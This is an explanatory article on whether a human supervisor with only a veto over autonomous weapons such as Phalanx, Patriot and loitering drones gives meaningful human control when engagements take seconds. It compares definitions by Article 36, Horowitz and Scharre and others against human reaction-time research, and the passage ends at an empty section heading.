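# Whether a human on the loop is enough for meaningful human control when weapons engage at high speed

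## What a human on the loop is

A human on the loop is a person who supervises a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself and who can stop it. Warships have used this arrangement for air defence since 1980, with guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without human approval while a sailor watches at a console and can stop the guns firing. It became contentious as armed forces moved towards similar autonomy in weapons that attack people, vehicles and buildings. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", the standard that human control over force must meet to carry moral or legal weight, which authors define differently. It is hardest to settle whether the power to stop a weapon can meet that standard when an engagement (one use of force against one target, from selection to effect) takes seconds or less.

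### One engagement from start to finish

The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against threats such as anti-ship missiles. According to a US Navy fact sheet quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the gun can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill on its own. When the radar detects an object, the computer checks whether its speed and course fit those of a threat. If they do, the gun tracks the object, fires once it is in range, and then checks whether anything is still flying.

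A human on the loop supervises a weapon's whole engagement sequence, which continues through to firing unless the supervisor stops it, or vetoes it. With a human in the loop, the sequence pauses after tracking, and the weapon fires only if an operator approves the shot. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated, though the person who activated it may have limited where and at what it fires.

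These labels fit a mode of operation better than a machine. South Korea's SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun on the border with the North, senses people by heat and motion and then waits for a soldier's command to fire, which puts the soldier in the loop. But the gun also has an automatic mode, according to an engineering magazine cited by Human Rights Watch. Autonomy can also differ between the functions of one weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and class the SGR-1 as autonomous in targeting only. A precision-guided munition is nearly the reverse, since a person chooses the target but the munition moves and triggers by itself.

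Whether a human is in or on the loop also depends on what the loop includes. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance. Similarly, a commander who orders an attack but leaves the choice of individual targets to the weapon can pass for a human in the loop if the loop covers the whole operation. The commander is not in the loop if it covers only the single engagement, which is where a veto has to work.

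### What happens when the operator does nothing

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but a weapon that the operator can only veto does. The two arrangements can look alike from the console, with the same display, the same few seconds to respond and one button to press.

An operator may not respond because they are watching another track, have misread the display, or are still deciding, or because the radio link has failed. Under an approval rule the weapon does not fire in any of these cases, whereas under a veto rule it fires in all of them, unless its designers have made it break off when it loses contact.

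A slow decision is dangerous under either rule. If the object on the radar is a missile, an operator who is slow to approve firing may lose the ship, which is why navies and armies accept a veto rule in air defence. If the object is an airliner, a supervisor who is slow to veto lets the weapon fire on it. The operator also needs a reason to fire, while the supervisor must find a reason to stop the weapon before it fires.

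At high speed it can be hard to tell from outside whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. Iron Dome, the Israeli system against short-range rockets, sends its operator a recommended response a split second after detection, and the operator must decide at once whether to fire. This is still approval, because no interceptor launches unless the operator acts. The land-based version of Phalanx, known as C-RAM, is less clear. A US Army publication describes an operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval and would put the operator in the loop. But the military analyst Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, wrote that the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it, which would put the operator on the loop.

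### Three things called engagement speed

Writers on these weapons use "speed" for three quantities that can vary independently of one another.

Closing speed is how fast the target and the weapon (or the thing it defends) approach each other. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers three kilometres in ten seconds.

The decision window is the time between the first sign that an engagement is coming and the moment after which nobody can stop it. Its length depends on the closing speed and on how far away the target is when the radar detects it. The same missile is 80 seconds from impact if the radar detects it at 24 kilometres, and ten seconds from impact if it detects it at three. The supervisor has less time than that, because a defensive gun has to fire before the missile arrives. Mantis, a German gun system for protecting bases, can open fire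 within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, so a supervisor who wants to prevent the first shot has at most that long. The window can also be short when the weapon is slow. A drone that cruises at the speed of a car but selects its target only in the final dive gives a supervisor very little time to object to the choice.

Engagement rate is how many engagements start per minute. It matters because one supervisor has to divide attention among them. At twelve a minute, each gets five seconds on average, even if every single one has a window of half a minute. (Rate of fire is something else. A Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute or more, but a burst at one missile is one engagement.)

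Closing speed matters to a supervisor only because it limits the time to intervene. Having enough time to handle each target on its own does not help if too many arrive at once, so a mass attack by slow, cheap drones can overload a person as thoroughly as one very fast missile.

### The weapons that serve as examples

Phalanx has a manual mode, in which a sailor must give permission to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the gun fires unless someone stops it. The supervisor can prevent a burst or cut one short, but cannot recall rounds already fired.

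Aegis, the combat system of many American and allied warships, connects their main radar to computers and missile launchers. Crews can set it to launch only when a person gives the order, or to fire by itself at any track that matches criteria they entered beforehand. In the automatic setting, the supervisor can veto a launch, and usually has more time to do so than with Phalanx because Aegis missiles reach much farther than Phalanx's gun.

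Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch; in its automatic mode, the system launches at targets it has classified as threats unless the operator intervenes. American air defence procedure includes an emergency "hold fire" order that applies to missiles in flight as well as those still on the launcher. Much of the evidence about human supervisors comes from Patriot and Aegis because both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

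Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles, detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile with small radars and destroys it close to the vehicle with a burst of projectiles. The crew can switch the system on and off, but it does not wait for them to approve each shot. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second, so in practice the crew can prevent Trophy from responding to such a close shot only by switching it off beforehand.

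Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area and dive into a target with an explosive charge. They differ greatly in how much control they leave to a person. The Israeli Harpy seeks out radar emissions by itself, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey has objected that it cannot tell an air defence radar from a radar an enemy has placed on a school. The related Harop accepts remote control in flight, so an operator can intervene as long as the link holds. Unlike the defensive systems, these weapons search for targets on the ground, where civilians may be nearby.

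### Where the phrase comes from

"In the loop" is older than "on the loop" and began as an engineering term. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Military writers also use "loop" to mean the cycle of observe, orient, decide and act, which each side in a fight tries to complete first.

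The United States Air Force (2009) made early official use of the newer phrase in its plan for unmanned aircraft to 2047, where it equated "man on the loop" with supervisory control. It expected computers to cut a full decision cycle to microseconds or less, and people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". They were to keep the power to override the system instantaneously during a mission, but the Air Force did not explain how they would do this when the machine finishes its cycle in microseconds.

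Three years later Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, quoted this forecast as a warning in *Losing Humanity*, which it wrote with a clinic at Harvard Law School. The report defined weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop, and many authors still use its definitions. Later users often drop its qualification that a weapon counts as fully autonomous, whatever its formal design, if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch wanted all such weapons banned. Schmitt and Thurnher recount in *Out of the Loop* that the report set off a lively debate among lawyers. Official terms differ from the report's. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its "human-in-the-loop weapon" to the "semi-autonomous weapon system" of American policy, which also has a category for operator-supervised weapons.

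The phrase still appeals to the armed forces because of speed. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance". In his account, people would still make the decisions that were ethically theirs. DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, would drop this vocabulary, partly because it doesn't set a minimum for how much the human must contribute.

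### Weapons that engage without approval in 2026

Defensive weapons with an automatic mode have been widespread for decades. By 2012, the manufacturer of Phalanx had built 890 Phalanx systems for the navies of 25 countries.

Attack drones have mostly needed a human to approve the target. According to *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet Meduza's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones picked their own targets within a selected area and killed at least two soldiers.

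On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, but no antennas. They think an operator programmed the flight to the petrol station and the drone then chose what to hit there, perhaps the propane tanks. The account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They showed reporters the remains of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. If they are right about the missing antennas, no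 supervisor could have sent these drones a veto, so any human supervisor was out of the loop rather than on it.

Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is itself testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, and no deaths had been reported there as of August. In late November, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cited Ukrainian intelligence that there were now drones and cruise missiles able to search for and choose targets themselves.

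## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from 2013. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, wrote a briefing for diplomats in Geneva called *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). It describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, since nothing happens until they press, but they hardly control the weapon. Article 36 (2014) expected no state to defend weapons without any human control, so the dispute is about what kind of control is enough.

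Whether a supervisor has meaningful human control depends largely on the role of a working veto. A veto is necessary if there can be no meaningful control without it, sufficient if it is enough by itself, and contributory if it adds to control but something else could do the same job. Authors disagree about whether it is necessary, but none of those discussed here treats it as sufficient for every weapon.

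### Informed action and timely intervention

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three requirements in Article 36's original definition. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The definition does not require a power to veto the attack. A veto also cannot replace the positive action, because an attack that goes ahead when the supervisor does nothing has started without that action, unless switching the weapon on counts as starting the attack.

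Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) sets out four requirements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. There must be timely human judgement and action, with "a potential for timely intervention" to stop the weapon. There must also be accountability to a certain standard.

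Roff and Moyes (2016) explain in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine, so a weapon that behaves well on a test range may be unpredictable in a city. They say transparency means an operator can find out which goals and reasons led the system to act, and timely action means a person activates the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant.

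They write that a system faster than people should have some feature for timely intervention by "either another system, process, or human", and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Nobody can react within a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, so at that speed an automatic cut-off would have to intervene. But they also write that the key is for a person or persons to be able to act and intervene. On the most natural reading, meaningful control requires some means of intervening and people who can start and stop the wider process, while a human veto over each engagement contributes to control but isn't necessary.

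The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, set a stricter standard in 2014, with three minimum conditions. The human must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to changes since the planning stage. They must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm, and have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting it. This standard requires a working veto, but a veto is of little use to a supervisor who has no time to deliberate.

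### Whether a weapon has to be stoppable

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reject the requirement to be able to abort. Their own definition also has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
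3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre reach this definition by looking at weapons that armed forces already use without controversy and requiring any definition to cover them. Most projectiles, starting with thrown rocks, have been impossible to recall. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to launch a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and the missile then guides itself. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot understands the weapon and judges the situation. They argue that if a definition excluded this case, human control would hardly ever have existed in war.

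In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) also argues on humanitarian grounds that a rule requiring every attack to be stoppable could forbid the safer of two weapons. A commander may have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a crewed bomber. The munition often puts fewer soldiers at risk, and because it is accurate, it needs less explosive force, which can also spare civilians.

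These arguments show that a veto is not necessary for every weapon, but the precedents are less helpful for weapons that choose their own targets. In the examples with missiles and bombs, a person has chosen the target before launch. Among Horowitz and Scharre's examples, only supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries had by 2015, select targets by themselves. In their account, people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the system, and watching it so that they can turn it off. The veto contributes to control there, alongside the two earlier decisions. None of their examples is a weapon that selects its own targets and nobody can stop.

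### Responsibility and moral agency

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) start from the conditions under which a person is responsible for an action. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) explains that they borrow "guidance control" from the literature on free will. A person has guidance control over an action if they can reason it through beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and decide by their own reasoning, without coercion or manipulation.

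Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, which apply to people and machines together. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

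A veto can help with tracking. A supervisor who recognises that the weapon has classified an airliner as a missile can act on a fact the weapon missed. But a weapon that broke off by itself would respond to the same fact, so tracking would not strictly require a veto if the weapon could do so reliably. Devitt reports an argument for banning autonomous weapons, which holds that they cannot follow the reasoning the law requires or adapt when morally relevant features of their surroundings change. If that is right, a human has to supply the missing judgement during the operation, and in unpredictable surroundings a human must, in practice, be able to intervene.

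Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, ask what the human is there to do. They give three roles, and control is meaningful only if humans fill all of them:

- **Fail-safe actor.** The human prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. People are useful here even if machines make fewer mistakes overall, because the mistakes differ. Tests have led image classifiers to take school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a person would hardly do.
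- **Accountability attractor.** Someone must be open to criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and a commander could plausibly plead that nobody foresaw a bizarre error of perception.
- **Moral agency enactor.** Decisions about people's lives, bodies and property must come from a moral agent, which a machine is not.

A veto suits the first role best, if it works in time. It is less reliable for the second, because it identifies a person to blame but does not ensure that the person could have acted. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. A veto does least for the third role, since a supervisor who fails to press a button has not necessarily decided that anyone should die.

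This helps to explain why Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a veto only for defensive weapons aimed at objects such as incoming missiles, under rules that states would agree on. They think humans must have some say over targeting unless very tight limits on area and time already settle the target, and they regard a veto as the weakest form of that say. They also warn that as offensive weapons get faster, supervision could become perfunctory, "leaving only the illusion of meaningful human control".

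### The human share as a number

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a human contributes to what a partly automated system does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

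This is zero if the value is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Y. The human's share of responsibility for the system's action Z is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The share is 0 if the automation's side completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of it.

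For a weapon whose human has the final word, the formula reduces to H(X|Y) / H(X), where Y is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and X is the human's choice to engage or abort. If a supervisor always follows the machine's classification, anyone who knows Y also knows X, so the remaining uncertainty and the supervisor's share are both zero. This is true whether the supervisor never looks at the screen or checks every object carefully and always finds that the machine was right.

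Suppose a weapon classifies 10 of every 100 objects as targets, and the supervisor vetoes one in ten of those engagements and never adds any. The share is about 0.11. If the supervisor instead decides each proposed engagement by coin toss, the share rises to about 0.35. The share therefore measures how much the human changes the outcome, but it doesn't measure whether those changes are good.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an ideally rational human who combines their own observations with the machine's. The human's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the human's, the share dropped below 20 per cent, and at more than triple it was close to zero. These figures apply when the human and the machine's designers put similar values on hits and mistakes. If their values differ a lot, the human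 relies less on the machine and has a larger share. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

Under this measure, a human has a share only if they can change the machine's choice, for example by vetoing it. Having that power is not enough, because an unused veto adds nothing. A human in the loop and a human on the loop can get the same score, because in the model they differ only in whether they must press a button to engage or to abort. The measure is seriously limited at high speed because the model leaves out time. A supervisor with half a second to decide gets the same score as one with an hour if they make the same choices.

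### Engagement, attack or deployment

People disagree about vetoes partly because they disagree about what the human is supposed to control. Suppose a ship's captain switches a Phalanx gun to automatic mode at noon, and at six o'clock it fires at three missiles within a minute. Each burst is an engagement, the defence against all three might count as one attack, and the decision at noon was a deployment.

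If a person must control each engagement, the captain's decision at noon is too general. When the gun selects the target and fires without waiting for approval, a veto is necessary because it is the only remaining way to connect a person to each burst. If a person must control the attack as a whole, the veto only contributes to control, because a commander who knows roughly what will arrive, and from where, has already exercised some judgement about it. If a person must control the deployment, a veto over single engagements is nearly irrelevant, though the power to switch the weapon off still matters.

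Roff and Moyes argue that human control must apply to each individual attack. A human has to make a legal judgement about each one, and the weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. General orders from senior commanders are not enough. However, Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not fix how large an attack can be, in area, duration or number of targets. They fear that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as an attack until commanders know too little about the context to predict what will happen.

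Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level of decision-making at which humans must exercise control. In their example of a squad storming a building, one commander has set the rules of engagement, another has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. They regard all three decisions as meaningful. The example also shows that people, like machines, make very fast decisions, although in this case a person still makes the final one.

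DiNapoli would apply the standard to the system as a whole. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes, though not necessarily every one. He imagines a supervisor who cannot follow each drone in a swarm but sees the results and corrects the swarm when some drones go wrong. He therefore thinks definitions requiring the ability to intervene are too narrow. His approach works for errors that build up over many engagements, but it does not protect the first person the swarm attacks by mistake.

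The relevant length of time also differs at each level. Devitt notes that control over a projectile depends on how long after the human decision it takes effect, and on what might change in between. The engagement at six o'clock takes seconds, but a human may have made the last decision before it six hours earlier.

### Three thought experiments

The table applies the accounts to three cases. In the first, a person fires a weapon whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. In the second, an alert and well-informed supervisor has a veto button, but it is disconnected and nobody knows. In the third, the button works but the supervisor is asleep, and the weapon never makes a mistake. The verdicts on the second and third cases are inferences from the definitions.

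| Account | Button and light | Disconnected button | Sleeping supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | No control | No control, unless something else can intervene | Probably no control |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No control | Doubtful | Possible, through the decision to activate |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | None by this person | None by this person, but possible by others | Possible, if someone responsible understood the weapon |
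| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No control | No control | No control |
| Douer and Meyer | Share of 0 | Share of 0 | Share of 0 |

A person who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on has more power over it than any supervisor, because it never fires without them. But they have no basis for using that power, so the ability to stop a weapon is not enough for meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this person with a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Both respond to signals from a machine, but the pilot also knows enough about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether to fire.

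The supervisor with the disconnected button, by contrast, has knowledge and judgement but no power. Douer and Meyer describe a similar mismatch as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a duty without the authority to carry it out. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, so for them the disconnected button need not rule out meaningful control by itself. But a commander who activated the weapon believing that the supervisor could stop it was misinformed, which undermines the decision to activate it too. If a connected button takes longer to work than the decision window allows, it is no more useful in that engagement than a disconnected one.

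The accounts disagree most about the sleeping supervisor, because nothing goes wrong in that case. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of why control matters. On the first, control is a means of ensuring that people use weapons lawfully, so a supervisor whose weapon never errs has nothing to do. On the second, control is a separate requirement, which a weapon can fail even if every attack complies with existing law. Amoroso and Tamburrini's third role fits the second view, because if the weapon kills people while the supervisor sleeps, no moral agent has made the decision, however accurate the weapon is.

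Even on the first view, someone has to know that the weapon never makes mistakes. Devitt argues that a soldier who correctly identifies a civilian by luck does not have knowledge, and that protecting civilians should not depend on luck. The same applies to a commander who lets the supervisor sleep without good evidence that the weapon is reliable. No real weapon is guaranteed never to make a mistake, so this case helps test what control is for, but it does not justify letting a real supervisor sleep.

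### Whether the term is too vague

Several states told a United Nations meeting in 2015 that the concept of meaningful human control was too vague, subjective and unclear. In Crootof's example, one state could take it to require human approval of every action, a second could be satisfied with a supervisor who has a veto, and a third could regard the original programming as enough control. All three could endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether the same weapon meets it. More detailed definitions would not end the disagreement, because states would then argue about what counts as an "informed" decision or "sufficient" information.

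Crootof nevertheless thinks the vagueness may be a strength. States often agree on a general principle first and work out its meaning in practice. The law already bans weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering, and both bans are clear in extreme cases but open to dispute in others. For example, campaigners held that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, while the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not. DiNapoli likewise compares meaningful human control to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which courts apply without a complete list of rules.

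Crootof would also reject any reading of "meaningful human control" that weakens the existing duties to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. This would rule out a demand for more human control that put soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

This is a good answer to the claim that the term is useless, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody can test a weapon against it. Someone who just presses a button when a light comes on lacks meaningful control on every account, and an informed person who approves each shot has it on most. The general principle doesn't settle whether a trained supervisor with half a second to use a working veto has it. Some authors have tried to make the standard easier to apply. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes assessing each weapon on three factors: time, geography and discernment.

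## The argument from speed: the stop command arrives too late

The disconnected button is a thought experiment, but the argument from speed holds that real supervisors are in the same position whenever an engagement is too short for them to stop. The argument doesn't assume that supervisors are tired or badly trained, and it applies just as much to one who never looks away from the screen and never misjudges what is on it. In steps, it runs:

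1. A veto controls an engagement only if it takes effect before the point of no return, after which nobody can stop the weapon's effect on the target.
2. Stop time, which covers the supervisor's response and the weapon's halt, has a human minimum.
3. Some decision windows are shorter than that minimum.
4. In those engagements the veto therefore controls nothing, however good the supervisor is.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. People can still dispute how long the minimum time is, how many engagements are shorter than that, and whether designers could change either.

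*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes measuring human control as a weighted sum of five scores: how well the state using a weapon understands it, how well the state can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time there is to intervene. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, and a weapon gets full marks for it if a designated operator can abort at any moment. Because the scores are added, a weapon that leaves the operator no time to intervene still gets the full 0.30 for having an abort button. If the first premise is right, the override and time scores should be multiplied, so that a weapon with a zero for time gets no credit for override.

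### How long it takes to stop a weapon

Stop time has five parts:

stop time = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + halting

The supervisor does the first four steps and the weapon does the last. Little research exists on weapon supervisors, so most of the figures come from laboratory reaction tests and studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars.

In the simplest reaction test, people press a button whenever anything appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, gave this test to 1,469 people aged 18 to 65, who clicked a mouse as soon as a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. They took 0.23 seconds on average, or 0.21 after correction for equipment delays. Detecting the bull's-eye accounted for about 0.13 seconds.

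That test involves no choice, so a supervisor who reacted the same way would stop every engagement, right or wrong. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), by the same researchers, added a choice. It showed 1,466 people coloured letters, one at a time, and asked them to press one button for a blue P and another for anything else. The average reaction time rose to 0.55 seconds, of which people spent 0.32 seconds telling the letters apart and choosing a button. They were slower when a letter shared its colour or shape with the blue P, and they pressed the wrong button about 6.5 per cent of the time. Half a second is therefore a reasonable minimum for a supervisor who has to tell two things apart. A supervisor would likely need longer, since the people tested had a clean screen, a simple rule and a new letter every second or two.

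Drivers who take over from an automated car do something closer to a supervisor's job, since they have to notice a signal or hazard, understand it, choose a response, and move their hands and feet into position. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. It measured the time from the takeover request, or from the event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. It fell to 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with a collision eight seconds away or less, and rose to 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

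Average response times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign, but nearly 20 seconds to respond when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. The long times are partly a matter of choice, since drivers with a minute to spare have no reason to hurry.

Averages also hide slow individuals, as Martens and Zhang (2020) note about their own pooled figures in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. When 26 people drove at a simulated 70 miles per hour in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, their non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Simulators may exaggerate takeover times, however. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds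 from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars.

A driver can brake without understanding much of the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding separately in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway, with each video lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their count of the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars up to about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Speed is one of the main differences between a missile and an airliner, but a radar console can display it as a number, while a driver has to judge it by watching.

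Other experiments give similar figures for how long understanding takes. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain awareness. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers got 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning before a hidden hazard. They needed at least 8 seconds to detect a pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

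The danger continues for a while after the person acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed recordings of 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver assistance switched off. When drivers braked, the time left before a collision kept shrinking, on average, until about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. A weapon has its own delays, because the stop command has to travel over a link and the gun or launcher has to respond.

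A supervisor differs from these drivers in ways that could make the response faster or slower. A supervisor is trained, should already be watching the display, and only has to press a button. Many of the drivers were reading or using a phone, but they were only slightly slower on average, at 2.82 seconds compared with 2.46 for drivers without such a task. Nearly all the drivers also got a signal to take over, which shortened responses by about 0.6 seconds in experiments that compared driving with and without one. A supervisor usually gets no signal that the weapon has made a mistake. A supervisor also has more reason to hesitate than a driver, because stopping a ship's gun needlessly may lead to the loss of the ship, while needless braking does very little harm.

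### Worked timings

The table compares these response times with the time to impact in five cases. It assumes that each projectile flies straight at a constant speed and that the gun has a range of 1.5 kilometres. The missile skims the sea, so the earth's curvature hides it from a radar some 20 metres above the water until it is about 27 kilometres away. "Yes" means that the average response would be shorter than the time to impact.

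| Case | Time to impact | Choose between two buttons (0.55 s) | Respond as in an urgent takeover (2.25 s) | Take in a simple traffic scene (7 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, first seen at 27 km | 90 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile at 850 m/s, first seen at 27 km | 32 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile at 300 m/s, at gun range of 1.5 km | 5 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile at 850 m/s, at gun range of 1.5 km | 1.8 s | Yes | No | No |
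| Rocket grenade at 300 m/s, fired from 50 m | 0.17 s | No | No | No |

A grenade travelling at 200 metres per second would cover 50 metres in 0.25 seconds. That is long enough for a reflex, but an average person could not react to a flash of light in that time, let alone make a choice. The operator would have even less time to decide, because the weapon has to fire before the grenade hits.

Singer thought a C-RAM operator had about half a second to use a veto, which is slightly less than the average time people took to sort letters with two buttons. The German Mantis can open fire in 4.5 seconds. That is long enough for an urgent takeover, but shorter than the 7 seconds of looking that improved people's understanding of what was happening on a motorway.

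The missile cases also show that the decision window differs from the time to impact. Suppose the supervisor wants to prevent the gun's first burst, and the gun fires as soon as the target comes within 1.5 kilometres. If the system marks the track as a threat when the radar first detects it, the supervisor has 85 seconds to object to engaging the slower missile and 30 seconds for the faster one. With the same missiles and gun, if the system marks the track only when it comes within range and fires at once, the supervisor has no time to object.

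### Windows set by physics and windows set by firing rules

The grenade is in the air for less time than a judgement takes, so no change to the defensive system's rules could give the crew time to judge that shot. For the missile, the physical limit is 90 or 32 seconds, and the designers decide how much of that time the supervisor gets.

In many attacks on the ground, physics does little to limit the supervisor's time to intervene. If a loitering munition flying at 30 metres per second selects a parked lorry from two kilometres away and shows its choice to the supervisor, the supervisor has over a minute to stop it. If it selects the lorry in the last 100 metres of a dive at 50 metres per second, the supervisor has two seconds, even though the lorry poses no greater threat. One simple test of whether the threat itself makes the window short is what would happen if the weapon waited another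 ten seconds. A grenade fired at a defended vehicle would hit it, whereas the lorry would probably still be there.

The target might also have driven off, which is part of the military case for short windows. Targets move, launchers fire and hide, and an enemy may be faster. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing but cannot speed up a human decision. A force that keeps people at that step would then be slower than an enemy that does not. *Human vs Machine*, another Cipher Brief article, raises the problem for Ukraine, where there can be more targets than any operator can review and engagements can outpace human reactions.

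These pressures are real, but they leave a commander a choice that the flight time of a grenade does not. The commander can accept losing some lorries in order to make fewer mistakes. The third premise is therefore unavoidably true for last-moment defence against projectiles. For most attacks on people, vehicles and buildings, it is true only if someone has built or set the weapon to act that fast.

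### What a late stop can still prevent

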